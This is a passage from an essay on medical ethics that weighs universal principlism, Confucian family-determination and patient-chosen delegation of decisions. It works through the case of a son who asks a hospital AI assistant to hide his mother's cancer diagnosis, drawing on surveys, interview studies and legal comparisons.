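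Some universalists would base the standard on human rights alone. Robert Baker argues that rights suit global health better than common morality because common morality can't account for cultural diversity. Macklin replies, in *Another Defense of Common Morality* (2022), that Baker fails to show that the rights approach is any more sensitive to culture. The mother would be told her diagnosis under either account, so the dispute makes little difference to her.

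### From a principle to a local rule

A universal principle is too abstract to guide a hospital's daily decisions, so people have to specify it. In the philosopher Henry Richardson's account, which Beauchamp and Childress adopt, this means stating who should do or avoid something, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. "Respect autonomy" might become "do not hide a competent adult's diagnosis from her against her wishes", and then "before a biopsy, ask each patient who should hear the result, and record the answer". Another hospital could specify the same principle differently, and Annoni notes that two conflicting specifications can both be compatible with the common morality.

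In *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect for Autonomy* (2026), Charlene Tan and Ruth Neo use this idea to defend the principle against Confucian critics. They describe themselves as Chinese Singaporeans familiar with Confucian beliefs and ways of life. They answer two objections, that the principle exalts the lone individual and that it ignores decisions made by families.

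Tan and Neo answer the first objection by saying that Beauchamp and Childress let a patient rely on a community or tradition she accepts, and hold that she can autonomously choose to hand over a decision. They answer the second by saying that specification can settle who the decision-makers are. Childress and Beauchamp themselves say that a society may specify children's duties towards ageing parents in Confucian terms without contradicting the common morality. Tan and Neo argue that in Hong Kong or Singapore the principle could become a rule that an elderly patient and her adult children decide together. They cite research in Singapore suggesting that a family-centred process can preserve the patient's autonomy if staff formally ask which process she prefers, she chooses the family one, and she can still raise questions freely.

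The universal principle can guide hospitals only if some family practices still violate it. On Tan and Neo's account, relatives generally do violate it when they exclude the patient from consent without her knowledge or permission. Tan and Neo write that doctors should generally avoid this because it could harm her.

It keeps that content by excluding the practice that critics most wanted to defend, in which the family overrules the patient. Tan and Neo hold that overruling her would violate Confucian harmony and proper conduct, so in their argument the family consults her but never overrides her. Someone who thinks the family has its own authority would not see this as a concession. Ruiping Fan, for example, regards self-determination and family-determination as incommensurable principles, so on his view there is no shared principle to specify.

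Tan and Neo's argument about concealment is weaker. They say that respect for autonomy doesn't always oblige a doctor to reveal a diagnosis, even to a patient who asks, because other duties can override it. Their example, from Beauchamp and Childress, is a physician who receives an inconclusive scan of a patient's spine and says nothing alarming until a second test, but intends to tell the patient everything well before any decision about surgery. This justifies a short delay in sharing uncertain news, but not hiding a confirmed cancer indefinitely. If a general custom of sparing older people bad news were enough to override respect for autonomy, doctors could routinely withhold diagnoses from them, and the principle would no longer be universal in practice.

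A dispute over Japan concerns the same point. *Autonomy in Japan* quotes Sullivan's objection to Akabayashi, who defended a "family-facilitated" approach to consent. Sullivan argues that such a defence must either accept Beauchamp and Childress's principle or redefine autonomy to include family relations. The article replies that Akabayashi knew of the criticisms of principlism and had brought in relational autonomy because of them. Relational autonomy avoids Sullivan's dilemma only if the patient's wish still counts when she and her family disagree.

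Annoni thinks the difficulty is built into principlism, because an account detailed enough to guide doctors will contain so much of one particular morality that others may reasonably reject it, and an account everyone could accept will be too thin to guide anyone. A universalist can respond by defending only two rules: nobody may lie to a competent patient about her illness, and nobody may withhold what she wants to know. These rules leave most customs alone and still provide an answer for the son. Some people would reject even these rules, but other cultures would have to accept much less than if the standard were the whole of American medical ethics.

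### One standard for software

In *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025) propose principlism as the shared foundation for healthcare AI. Governments and companies have published many frameworks for responsible AI, some of which overlap or contradict one another. The team argues that regulators could write more consistent rules by building on principlism, because hospitals already know its four principles.

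The researchers, from universities and hospitals in St. Louis and Changsha, tested whether the principles were broad enough by searching two medical databases for articles published up to February 2024. They screened 10,107 abstracts, read 362 articles in full and kept 227, from 33 countries, though 40% came from the United States. They were able to sort every ethical issue concerning patients under one or more of the four principles, which came up about equally often: nonmaleficence in 148 articles, beneficence in 136, justice in 136 and autonomy in 130.

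The method made that result likely. The researchers started with the four principles as categories, and "do good" and "do no harm" are broad enough to hold almost any concern about patients. A stricter test would have also sorted the same articles under a rival framework and compared what each framework left out. The more informative finding is that two themes, the relationship between patient and clinician and the human side of care, had no counterpart in the general AI principles the team compared, so medical ethics seems to add something. But the review offers little evidence about families, because the consent these articles discuss is largely consent to the use of data and AI, and 42% of the articles were editorials.

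The stronger argument for a single standard is that an AI assistant reading one message from a stranger usually can't tell whom an exception would help, whereas a doctor who has known a family for years has some idea.

A fixed rule lets a hospital tell patients in advance what will happen to their results. The rule has to be specific to do this, and the four principles alone wouldn't be enough. Even a specific rule would leave some things unpredictable. In *Montgomery*, the judges accepted that a duty fitted to each patient would make lawsuits harder to predict, but thought the protection justified it. The hospital can promise that the mother will hear her result first, but it can't say in advance exactly how much detail she will need.

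The rule is also easier to audit. A tester could send the son's request in twenty languages, changing only the names and the home town, and count how often the assistant releases the result to him. Under one standard, any difference between languages is a fault. If the system is supposed to adapt, the tester first needs an agreed answer for each community to tell faults from intended differences. Uniform results would show only that the system followed the rule, not that the rule was right.

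The strongest argument for a single standard may be that it is harder to manipulate. If an assistant gave a patient's test result to anyone who typed "in our culture we don't tell the old", an estranged husband or a nephew hoping to inherit the house could get it. The assistant can't check whether the custom exists, let alone whether the patient follows it. Under a single standard, the same words might change the tone of the reply, but not who receives the result. A relative could still pretend to be the patient, so the hospital would need to verify identity separately.

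### Exporting one culture's ethics

Annoni quotes Søren Holm's 1995 objection that a theory developed from American common morality will reflect American society and may not transfer to other societies. AI strengthens this objection because a developer can build the theory into millions of consultations without persuading anyone, whereas a textbook writer has to persuade readers.

People can want the protection of consent without sharing the philosophy behind it. *Glocalization of bioethics*, which discusses consent to research, separates the practice from its usual justification, individual autonomy. Consent also builds trust and assures people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. A doctor following the Indian tradition of dharma, the path of righteousness, might respect patients because acting honourably requires it, without any theory of autonomy. The same holds for treatment, where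 a woman who has never wanted to run her own life may still resent being told that her cancer is an ulcer.

The objection also assumes that relatives who appeal to a culture speak for all its members. Tan and Neo quote a scholar of Confucian ethics who urges Chinese health workers to protect patients from manipulation or coercion by collective pressure, mostly from their families. In 2022 the World Medical Association, which represents over ten million doctors, unanimously adopted a revised code that makes individual informed consent a duty everywhere. Annoni considers this agreement remarkable, but objects that only physicians voted on rules that patients will live under.

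That criticism applies more strongly to AI companies, which have not spent even the four years deliberating that the doctors did. The replies to Holm therefore support the rule more than they support a company's right to impose it. A legislature or a hospital that answers to its patients could set the rule more legitimately.

### The reply to the son

An assistant built on this standard could refuse the son's request without lecturing him about autonomy. It would have to avoid confirming what the result shows, since a careless refusal could disclose the cancer. It might write: "I can see that you want to protect your mother. I can't share her results unless she agrees, and I can't tell her anything untrue about them. Her doctor will talk to her, and you can be there if she would like that. If there is something the doctor should know first, I can pass it on."

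The assistant would then send the doctor his message along with the result, so the doctor could try to reach her before she opened the report on her phone. If he added that she had attempted suicide after an earlier diagnosis, the doctor might have grounds to wait, where the law allows it. If he added that she would lose hope, the doctor would have a reason to choose the words carefully and ask who she wanted with her. If she answered that her son should handle everything, the assistant would write to him from then on, because she had asked it to.

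## The case for family and community decision-making

The assistant in that example writes to the son only because his mother has asked it to. Defenders of family-determination think this is the wrong basis for involving him. They would say he has standing of his own, because he is her son and because her cancer has happened to the whole family.

### Two principles of autonomy

Ruiping Fan set out the philosophical argument in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997). Fan argues that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy differ on three basic points, and therefore do not share the "abstract content" that universalists say autonomy has in every society.

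Fan (2000) restates the comparison in *Truth Telling to the Patient*. Under the Western principle, a competent patient has the final say over her own treatment, while under the East Asian principle her entire family has it. The Western principle defines the patient's good by her own desires and idea of a good life, so another round of chemotherapy isn't worth the misery if she thinks it isn't. The East Asian principle relies on an objective idea of the good life that her community shares, which her relatives can apply as well as she can. The Western principle also promotes independence, while the East Asian one upholds "harmonious dependence" between relatives. In Fan's account, the family is still supposed to decide for the patient's sake rather than put its own convenience first.

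If this is right, Tan and Neo can't fit family decisions under the universal principle, because adding detail to "the patient has the final say" can't turn it into "the family has the final say".

Fan's conclusion goes a little further than the comparison supports, because both principles keep the doctor from deciding. Fan (2018), in *A Confucian View of Informed Consent and the Issue of Vaccination*, writes that Confucians today must reject medical paternalism and leave final authority with patients and their families. So both principles hold, roughly, that outsiders should not control a decision that belongs to someone else. Fan could answer that this is empty until we know whose decision it is, which is what the two sides dispute. That seems a good answer, and it requires only that what the principles share is too general to settle the son's request, not that they share nothing at all.

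Fan makes a similar argument about truth-telling. The American physician Edmund Pellegrino had argued in 1992 that truth-telling is not merely a product of culture, because people cannot choose autonomously if others withhold or falsify the facts. Fan replies that every culture values truthfulness, but that cultures disagree about "when to tell how much of what truth to whom". In examples Fan borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Lutheran priests taught their children to tell everyone the truth whatever the consequences, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to strangers, who might use it for witchcraft against the family. Both groups honoured truthfulness, so Pellegrino's claim is true but doesn't help a doctor decide what to tell a patient.

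This argument works better against Pellegrino than in support of the ulcer story. Fan points out that most people would lie to the Gestapo about a Jewish friend hiding in their home. But that lie deceives an enemy to protect the friend, whereas the son wants the hospital to deceive the patient it is protecting. Every culture permits some lies, but that doesn't settle whether it should permit this one.

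### The trouble with asking her alone

Fan (2015), in *Family-Oriented Informed Consent*, argues that a hospital already treats the mother as an individual with sole authority if it asks whether she would like her family to decide, as a universalist might suggest. The question assumes that she may hand some of that authority to her relatives by stating her wish. On this view, someone who has always lived as part of a family would have to act as a separate individual to say that she wants her family to decide. Fan quotes Ryan Nash, another contributor to the volume, who says that asking in this way "already does violence" to family consent.

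Fan also argues that isolating a patient can make her decision less her own. Bioethicists usually say that an autonomous choice reflects the patient's values and beliefs. People work out what they value with those they depend on, and serious illness increases that dependence. A frightened patient may say confused things or contradict her lifelong commitments. A husband or daughter who has known those commitments for decades may be able to tell that she doesn't sound like herself.

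Relational autonomy is a plausible account of how people decide, and it counts against the design of some current software. A woman who opens a pathology report on her phone, alone and late in the evening, has full control over the information but nobody to help her think about it. A portal could at least offer to open the result with a relative on the line. But the argument supports only letting relatives take part, so a daughter could help her mother reason about a decision but would not have the authority to overrule her.

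Asking patients also imposes on them less than Fan suggests, because a patient who finds the question strange can say "talk to my son" and need not be asked again.

### Kwan's objection and the double veto

Some critics of family-determination are Confucians themselves. Ho Chuen Kwan (2021), in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, argues that Fan has misread the tradition. In Kwan's reading of the classics, harmony requires different moral personalities and peaceful cooperation, but not agreement, so a procedure that aims at a single family view would work against it. Confucianism also teaches people to do what they believe is right, which may not be what their relatives want.

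Kwan also argues, on practical grounds, that a right to decide for oneself lets a person withdraw from her family without cutting her off from it, and that she will mostly use this option when the relationship has become destructive. So the right does very little harm to a good family, and Fan's theory takes it away from the people who need it.

Fan replies that Kwan reads liberal individualism into the texts and falsely contrasts what the family decides with what a person judges to be right. Fan argues that in the Confucian tradition, people find out what is right by deciding together. Fan concedes that the classical texts do not state family-determination directly, and bases it instead on their wider teaching about the family and on the rituals they record.

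The concession matters for the history but not much for the ethics, since a modern reconstruction can be a good theory. Kwan's practical argument is harder to answer. A good family may well discover the right course by deciding together, but Kwan defends a right for patients who don't have such a family.

Fan's reply could protect her because it gives the individual and the family each moral authority and a veto on important matters that concern one member. Fan presents this as a middle way that rules out both parental domination and individual determination.

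Suppose doctors offer the mother an operation. With two vetoes, it goes ahead only if she and her family both agree. If her son insists and she refuses, the doctors don't operate, which is also what individual autonomy requires. If she wants the operation and her family refuses, the doctors still don't operate, whereas individual autonomy would let her have it. The double veto therefore protects her from treatment she doesn't want but lets her family block treatment she does want. It wouldn't help the young immigrant with a brain tumour, whose relative refused surgery on her behalf, if he used the family's veto.

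In a 2018 article, Fan says that patients should not have an exclusive right to refuse treatment, and that doctors should override a refusal if they agree with the family that it goes against the patient's medical interests. A mother who refused chemotherapy could then receive it anyway. This is hard to reconcile with giving patients a veto, unless Fan has changed position or treats the mother's refusal as a decision that the family can block.

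### Beyond Confucianism

Confucian writers have produced the most detailed theory, but similar ideas of the person occur elsewhere. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984) that a human being becomes a person gradually, by taking on roles and duties in a community, and can do so more or less successfully. He held that duties to the community come before individual rights. On this view, a patient who decides without consulting her relatives isn't exercising her personhood more fully than one who does.

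The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti had gone too far. In Gyekye's "moderate" communitarianism, the community only partly makes the person, who can still examine its values and reject some of them. This disagreement resembles the one between Fan and Kwan, and it means African communitarians can give different answers about who should decide. Even Menkiti's version doesn't obviously favour the son. Menkiti held that people grow into personhood over a lifetime, so an old woman should have more of it than her children, and a son who manages her illness without her knowledge fails to treat her that way.

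Abdulaziz Sachedina's *Islamic Biomedical Ethics* (2009) relies less on autonomy than on public benefit and a maxim against causing harm, so a treatment's effects on relatives are part of the moral question from the start. In Oman, Al-Saadoon and Al-Adawi object that standard consent sidelines social factors. Sachedina's argument is a reason to count relatives' interests, and the Omani objection is a reason to involve the family, but neither is enough reason to let the family decide.

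*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. Participants included health and computing professionals and ordinary residents. Groups looked at simple drawings of people talking, made up a story about the health problem in each, and later talked to a chatbot that played one of their characters. The researchers concluded that the patient and family often act as one unit, and that a health chatbot may be addressing several people even when only one is typing.

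Clinics, as well as families, can enforce the family's involvement in a patient's care. A resident of Lima said that older people who go to the doctor alone don't get seen, and that staff ask them, "Why have you come by yourself? Don't you have children?" One professional described places where the whole community receives health information and makes sense of it together.

Peters and colleagues also retell a story from India in which a health worker could not persuade a pregnant woman's in-laws to let her follow medical advice. The worker sent the family newspaper articles by doctors, and after about ten messages they agreed. Within 12 days the woman's haemoglobin had risen. A chatbot that advised only the woman would probably have achieved nothing, so it makes sense to address the family in a household like hers. But she needed her in-laws' permission to look after her own health, and a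 system that accepted their authority would also have had to accept their initial refusal.

The workshops can't establish how common any of this is, because the organisers recruited largely through personal and professional networks, most participants were in two countries, and the stories were invented. But the workshops do show that an assistant designed for one patient and one doctor would misunderstand many of the households that use it.

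### What patients say they want

The best-known figures come from *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995), a survey of 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers came from the same ethnic group as the people they interviewed, and the Korean and Mexican Americans all chose to answer in their own language.

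The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (Frank, Blackhall and colleagues, 1998) tabulates the answers.

| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide on life support | Family should decide | Doctor or someone else should decide |
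|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% | 26% | 15% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 14% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% | 57% | 16% |

At least 90% of every group thought the family should know, but the groups disagreed about whether the patient should know too. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than age, income, education or religion, so poverty or schooling alone doesn't explain the differences. Blackhall and colleagues warn that forcing the autonomy model on patients whose deepest values oppose it may be another version of "doctor knows best".

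Frank and colleagues describe a 79-year-old woman, whom they call Mrs. Kim, who was broadly typical of the Korean American group. Her account gives reasons that the percentages don't show. Some years earlier, she had needed an operation for early-stage cancer, and her children hid the diagnosis from her for about two years before telling her. She said they had done "a good thing" for her, since knowing would have caused her anguish. Another time, a nurse told her directly that a growth on her eyelid was cancer. She began putting her affairs in order, but the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

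Mrs. Kim didn't want machines to prolong her own life, but she expected her children to ask for them if they wished to see her "even one more day", because she thought that was the right thing for children to do. Asked about signing a directive, she said at one point that she would, but added that she didn't know how her children would deal with the situation even if she did. She saw the contradiction and accepted it. She saw leaving the decision to her children as part of being their mother.

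Her case is good evidence that a thoughtful person can want this arrangement and be glad of it afterwards. It is weaker evidence that concealment usually turns out well, because she survived and researchers cannot interview patients who died believing they had an ulcer. Some of the other Korean Americans the team interviewed were less sure of their children's support.

The survey has a similar limit. It is more than thirty years old, and its questions were about an imaginary patient, so a respondent could have been thinking of a parent or a spouse. Opinions on the subject can also change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite American surveys in which 90% of doctors in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, while 97% in 1979 had a policy of telling them.

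Even taken at face value, the figures don't establish Fan's theory. Frank and colleagues interpret Mrs. Kim and others like her as saying that they prefer to give their families control and that doing so expresses their autonomy. If so, her children have authority because she wants them to have it, and a defender of individual consent can accept this as her waiving her right to decide. But Fan claims that the family would have authority even if she didn't want it to. Counting the people who are happy with family control can't test that claim. We would have to consider the 28% of Korean Americans who thought the patient should decide, and ask whether their children may decide for them anyway.

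### Family authority on Chinese wards

Zhao, Birchley and Huxtable (2025), in *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, describe what happens when patient and family disagree. They interviewed 35 palliative care providers at nine sites in eastern China, including 13 physicians and 8 nurses. Principlism was the only framework any of them named when asked about medical ethics. They had learned it in training, and some had taken respect for autonomy to be its leading principle. One geriatrician summed up palliative care as "It's my life, it's my decisions."

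On the ward, however, the professionals all tended, to varying degrees, to put the family's decision first, even when the patient objected. They saw family involvement as natural and necessary, and Chinese law gives them some legal protection by letting doctors accept relatives' consent where informing the patient would be "inappropriate".

The researchers think better teaching would not fix principlism's failure here, because principlism treats the individual as the decision-maker and the family as a stand-in or a possible threat. In Confucian ethics the family itself decides, and filial piety, the duty of children to care for and defer to their parents, comes before other duties. If medical information belongs to the family, a doctor who tells a patient's son has not disclosed it to a third party, and insisting on seeing the patient alone is an intrusion. An AI system that treats every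 relative as an outsider would misjudge what privacy requires in such families.

That explains why the clinicians acted as they did but doesn't by itself justify it, and Zhao and colleagues say they have not yet reached conclusions about what ought to happen. Their most troubling case concerns a man of 97 who had recovered from respiratory failure. He told his geriatrician that if it happened again and recovery looked unlikely, he did not want intensive care or a breathing tube. About a month later his condition worsened. His daughter was distraught and his son insisted on doing everything possible. Doctors inserted a breathing tube, removed it, reinserted it and finally cut an opening in his windpipe. He died soon afterwards.

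Under the double veto, his refusal should have been enough, so what his family and doctors did was wrong by Fan's theory, at least in that version. The case also shows why loving relatives may not choose what the patient wants. Zhao and colleagues note that Chinese adult children show filial devotion by making sure their parents receive every possible treatment, and Mrs. Kim thought that others would call children unfilial if they let a parent die. Relatives under that pressure may find it very hard to stop treatment, whatever the patient has said.

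The clinicians were uneasy about such outcomes, and some had found ways to avoid them. One oncologist's ward refuses to admit patients whose families want to hide the truth until the very end. A nurse described holding family meetings and, if these failed, asking the patient whether he wanted to name a different relative as his representative. Both practices keep family decision-making in place but give the patient somewhat more power than the theory of family authority requires.

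### The people a family can silence

The 97-year-old's doctor knew his wishes, but many patients never get to state theirs. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, report that Chinese families and doctors are more likely to leave out of decisions patients who are old, female or dangerously ill. In the Latin American workshops, women from the Peruvian highlands said that husbands and in-laws often stop women from going to the doctor, especially if the staff are men. Fan wrote that whether male and female patients are treated differently still needed study.

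Li and colleagues interviewed 13 patients, 14 family carers and 9 health professionals in Beijing and Tianjin in 2018. Most participants considered family consent better for patients when they thought as carers, but most wanted the information and a chance to decide when they imagined or remembered being the patient. This makes it harder to defend family consent as what Chinese people want. It also makes the Los Angeles survey harder to interpret, since its respondents may have answered as sons and daughters.

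Participants described delayed treatment, patients who felt psychologically abandoned, and patients who could not manage an illness they didn't know they had. Doctors often ignored a patient's questions if the family had already asked them to say nothing. One doctor made the patient sit out of earshot while he talked to the relatives.

The sample was small, and only three of the 13 patients had been misled at first. But earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite also found that patients whose diagnosis was hidden from them were no less anxious or depressed, and that they died sooner. Families may be more likely to hide the worst diagnoses, which could partly explain the shorter survival and could also mask some emotional benefit. Still, defenders of hiding a diagnosis usually argue that it spares patients distress, and they ought to be able to show that it does.

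A defender of family decision-making can reply that individual consent doesn't stop families from silencing patients. A husband who controls his wife can tell her at home what to sign, and the hospital will record it as her free choice. If staff meet the family openly, they have some chance of seeing who interrupts whom. The patient will also go home to her family, and a doctor who has antagonised them may leave her worse off.

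In the 2018 article, Fan encourages patients to take part in deliberation. Fan also limits the family's authority by requiring a doctor to speak to the patient directly when nothing shows that the relatives are concerned for her, or when their wishes are grossly at odds with her medical interests. These conditions would catch a nephew who wants the patient's house if he let that motive show, but might not if he hid it.

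Fan's conditions would miss the case of the 97-year-old because they detect neglect and bad medicine. His children were plainly concerned for him and demanded more treatment; the problem was that they disagreed with him. The conditions also depend on a doctor who can watch the family together. An AI assistant that has only one affectionate message from a son has almost no evidence to judge by, so a family-based system needs more human involvement than one that writes to the patient.

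### What the son would hear, and the ulcer

An assistant built on this view would first recognize the son's right to be involved. Where the law allowed, it would not send the report to his mother's phone until the family had met the doctor. But it shouldn't assume that the son speaks for the whole family. Fan's definition of the family includes the patient and normally her spouse and all her children, and any of the others might disagree with him.

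It might write: "Thank you for looking after your mother. The doctor would like to go through her result with the family before anyone speaks to her about it. Who should be there, and who usually speaks for you all? Please tell the doctor what she has said about wanting to know. I won't write to her until you have talked, and the doctor will help you decide what to say."

*Truth telling in medicine* (2004), which Fan co-wrote, defends hiding the truth, and lying when necessary, to serve what the family sees as the patient's best interests. Under the 2018 article, too, a doctor may normally follow a family's wish to conceal a diagnosis. Together, the two texts would allow the hospital to tell the mother that she has an ulcer, provided that the family was united and caring and the treatment was sound.

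The double veto, however, supports telling the patient the truth. A woman who has cancer but believes she has an ulcer can't weigh a few more months of life against the sickness that chemotherapy may cause, so she can't make an informed decision about whether to use her veto. *Family requests to withhold the truth from patient*, a Hong Kong teaching case with a commentary by Tse, describes a son who doesn't want his mother, Mrs. Kwok, to know the truth. The surgeon asks what will happen when she wakes up with a large cut in her abdomen.

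Fan could respond with the 2018 article's argument that people in the Confucian tradition have autonomously accepted the family's authority. If so, the mother may have consented long ago to the kind of protection her son has in mind, as Mrs. Kim evidently had. But whether she consented is a question about her in particular, and the only evidence in the invented case is a message from her son.

So Fan can't defend both lying to the patient and giving her a veto she can use. The family may hear the diagnosis first, choose when to tell her and soften the words, and she may tell them she would rather not know. But if she is to be able to use her veto, they may not give her a false diagnosis while she still has a treatment to accept or refuse. An AI assistant that respected the veto would therefore decline to write the ulcer note and would pass the son's request to the doctor.

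## The case for letting each patient choose who decides

Only the mother can say whether she accepts her family's protection, and in the invented case nobody has asked her. The hospital could ask before anyone hears the result. She might want to hear everything herself, hear it with her son beside her, or leave both the news and the decisions to him. The assistant would then follow her answer, whatever people of her age and background usually prefer. Blackhall and colleagues likewise advised doctors to ask their patients, based on their Los Angeles survey.

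### What relational autonomy claims

This position rests mostly on relational autonomy, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar set out in a collection of essays in 2000. Relational theories share the conviction that "persons are socially embedded" (Mackenzie and Stoljar, quoted in Baumann 2008). They hold that people's identities form within relationships, and that race, class, gender and ethnicity help to shape them.

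Earlier feminists often distrusted autonomy because it seemed to mean the self-sufficiency of the self-made man. Mackenzie and Stoljar's contributors kept the ideal of governing one's own life without requiring self-sufficiency. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, similarly objected that if autonomy demands independence, it is inconsistent with "loyalty, objectivity, commitment, benevolence, and love".

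The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal from constitutive versions of the theory. On a causal account, relationships strengthen or weaken a person's ability to run her life. A son who goes over his mother's scan results with her may strengthen that ability, while one who answers every question for her may weaken it. On a constitutive account, certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the important choices in her life. A woman whose husband would throw her out for refusing an operation lacks that power, however clearly she reasons.

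Under both accounts, relatives can be a source of autonomy, so a hospital has no reason to treat them as a threat in general. But neither account supports giving them a veto, because a relationship is valued for how it helps the patient control her own life, and a veto takes some of that control away.

Relational autonomy is less clearly defined than its popularity suggests. In *Relational autonomy* (2019), Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans reviewed 50 articles that apply the idea to end-of-life care. They found no agreed definition, though most of the theorists wanted to revise the principle of autonomy rather than abandon it. *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* (2020), by the same three scholars, argues that autonomy comes in degrees and unfolds over time. Their example is Mr. Philip, a 45-year-old man dying of liver cancer in a Belgian palliative care unit. He asks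 his doctor for euthanasia, then suspends the request after a long talk with a priest. He renews it the next evening, after a rectal bleed and a bitter argument with his sister. He would probably pass a test of competence, and no new medical facts explain the changes. If a hospital asked him only once, the answer it acted on would depend on the conversation he had just had.

### Delegating to the family, or losing out to it

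Alfahmi (2022), in *Patients’ preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions*, applies four scenarios from the 2019 review to Saudi hospitals. In compromised autonomy, the family or the doctor decides for a competent patient, either ignoring the patient's wishes or never checking what they are. In delegation, the family or the doctor decides because the patient prefers it. In shared decision-making, the patient and doctor decide together, and relatives join in if the patient wants them. In the fourth scenario, individual autonomy has priority, and the patient decides with no help beyond what the consent procedure requires.

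Delegation and compromised autonomy can look the same to an observer. In both cases, a son might hear his mother's results, sign the form and speak for her. The only difference is whether she wanted him to, and a hospital can't learn that from local custom.

According to Alfahmi, doctors in Saudi Arabia commonly tell relatives a diagnosis before they tell the patient, or hide it from the patient if the family asks them to. The health ministry's 2019 guidelines let a pregnant woman authorise a relative, or someone outside the family, to consent for her. But in a disturbing example from the same section, a gynaecologist proposes a caesarean because it is easier, and the woman, whose baby is stable, refuses. The team then tells her husband that the baby might come to harm, and he forces her to have the operation. Alfahmi can't tell whether the ministry means this as a warning. Even if she had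 authorised her husband earlier, her refusal should have ended his authority, because the choice of who decides is hers only if she can change it.

Clinicians elsewhere can make the same mistake out of respect for cultural differences. Alfahmi cites a case in an American hospital where a Saudi husband consented to his wife's surgery and hid from her that it might affect her fertility. The doctor, whose training had stressed accepting such differences, let him. A medical AI that adapted its answers to a patient's nationality could repeat that mistake in every hospital that used it.

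Alfahmi proposes asking every patient, in every medical encounter, what she wants to know and what role her family should have. She may delegate decisions or share them, but if she and her family disagree, she has the final say. Alfahmi finds support in *Beyond individualism* (Dove, Kelly and colleagues, 2018), which treats interdependence as central to autonomy but accepts a relational approach only if nobody else's voice has replaced the patient's.

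As an exception, Alfahmi would let doctors delay or limit bad news for a patient with, say, heart disease or depression, even one who has chosen to keep her family out of it. Alfahmi suggests using standard risk scores to identify such patients but concedes that these scores don't include stress. A patient's general risk of a heart attack is a poor guide to how one careful conversation would affect her. It would be more consistent with the rest of the proposal to ask her in advance whether she would like any difficult news in stages.

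### How to ask without telling

Kolmes, Ha and Potter (2024), in *Responding to Cultural Limitations on Patient Autonomy*, describe an 83-year-old Russian woman with a newly diagnosed cancer, whose husband asked that nobody tell her. The care team talked to her separately about her values and withheld medical information until they understood them. She wanted the team to follow her husband's request, so they did. Insisting on telling her would have given her news she didn't want. The team could have reached the same outcome by obeying her husband without asking her, but only because he happened to be right about her wishes.

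The Russian woman waived information. Another patient might want to know everything and still leave the choice to a daughter. To waive information validly, a patient needs some idea of what she is giving up. She needn't know the result, but she does need to know that the tests could find something serious, that treatment might involve hard choices, and that she can change her mind. Edmund Pellegrino, quoted in *Autonomy in Japan*, thought autonomy was universal but added that the patient "must decide how much autonomy he or she wishes to exercise".

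A clinician or an AI assistant could put questions like these to the mother, ideally before any test:

- "We ask everyone this before tests. When your results come, good or bad, would you like to hear them in full, in outline, or through someone you choose?"
- "Would you like anyone with you when the doctor explains them?"
- "If there is a choice of treatments, would you like to make it yourself, make it together with someone, or leave it to someone else?"
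- "If you and that person wanted different things, what should we do?"
- "Is there anyone at home whose needs we should keep in mind when we plan your treatment?"
- "When should we ask you again? You can change any of these answers whenever you like."

The question about disagreement probably matters most. Many people who say "ask my son" mean that they want his advice, and would be astonished to learn that he could overrule them. Somebody should also ask the patient these questions while her son is out of the room, and he should not interpret for her. Scharf, Voigt and colleagues (2021), in *What Should Clinicians Do When a Patient's Autonomy Undermines Her Being Treated*, note that language barriers already impede communication with patients, and that requests from relatives to lie or withhold a diagnosis complicate it further.

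Meanwhile, the assistant could tell the son: "I can't discuss any results, but I've passed your message to her doctor. We ask all patients how they want to hear their results and who should be involved. If your mother wants you to handle this, we'll be glad to work with you."

A nervous patient may take the question itself as bad news. How much she can infer from it depends on whom else the hospital asks. Suppose 20% of patients who have a certain biopsy have cancer. If staff question all of those with cancer and 10% of the others, a patient who is asked has a 71% chance of having cancer (0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08)). If they question everyone beforehand, her chance stays at 20%. This is a good practical reason for Alfahmi's rule of asking every patient.

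The hospital also has to be consistent after the patient has chosen. If a woman chooses to hear her results through her son, but the hospital sends good results straight to her and only bad ones to him, she will soon realise that hearing nothing means bad news. All her results therefore have to go through him. For the same reason, no hospital can fully satisfy patients who want to hear only good news, as 13% did in a British study cited by Alfahmi.

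The ideal time to ask the mother has passed because her result is already in, and where the law requires immediate release, she may open it before anyone reaches her. A doctor could still raise the questions at an ordinary appointment, as Kolmes and colleagues' team did when they already had a diagnosis, but she might guess the result. That is a drawback of asking late, but it seems less serious than never finding out what she wanted.

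### A written refusal that the family opposes

When a patient can no longer speak, her earlier answers may be the hospital's only evidence of what she wanted. Conflict with her family is hardest to resolve when she refused a treatment in writing and they now demand it.

*When advance directives clash with family consent* (Luo, Cho and Cho, 2026) compares the law in mainland China and South Korea as it stood in September 2025. China's Civil Code supports informed consent, notably in Article 1219, but doesn't make advance directives enforceable nationwide, so when a patient lacks capacity, doctors usually rely on the consent of her family or guardian. In Shenzhen, however, Article 78 of the city's medical regulations, revised in 2022, requires hospitals to respect a clear wish that a patient expressed in writing or on video while competent, if it is noted in her medical record.

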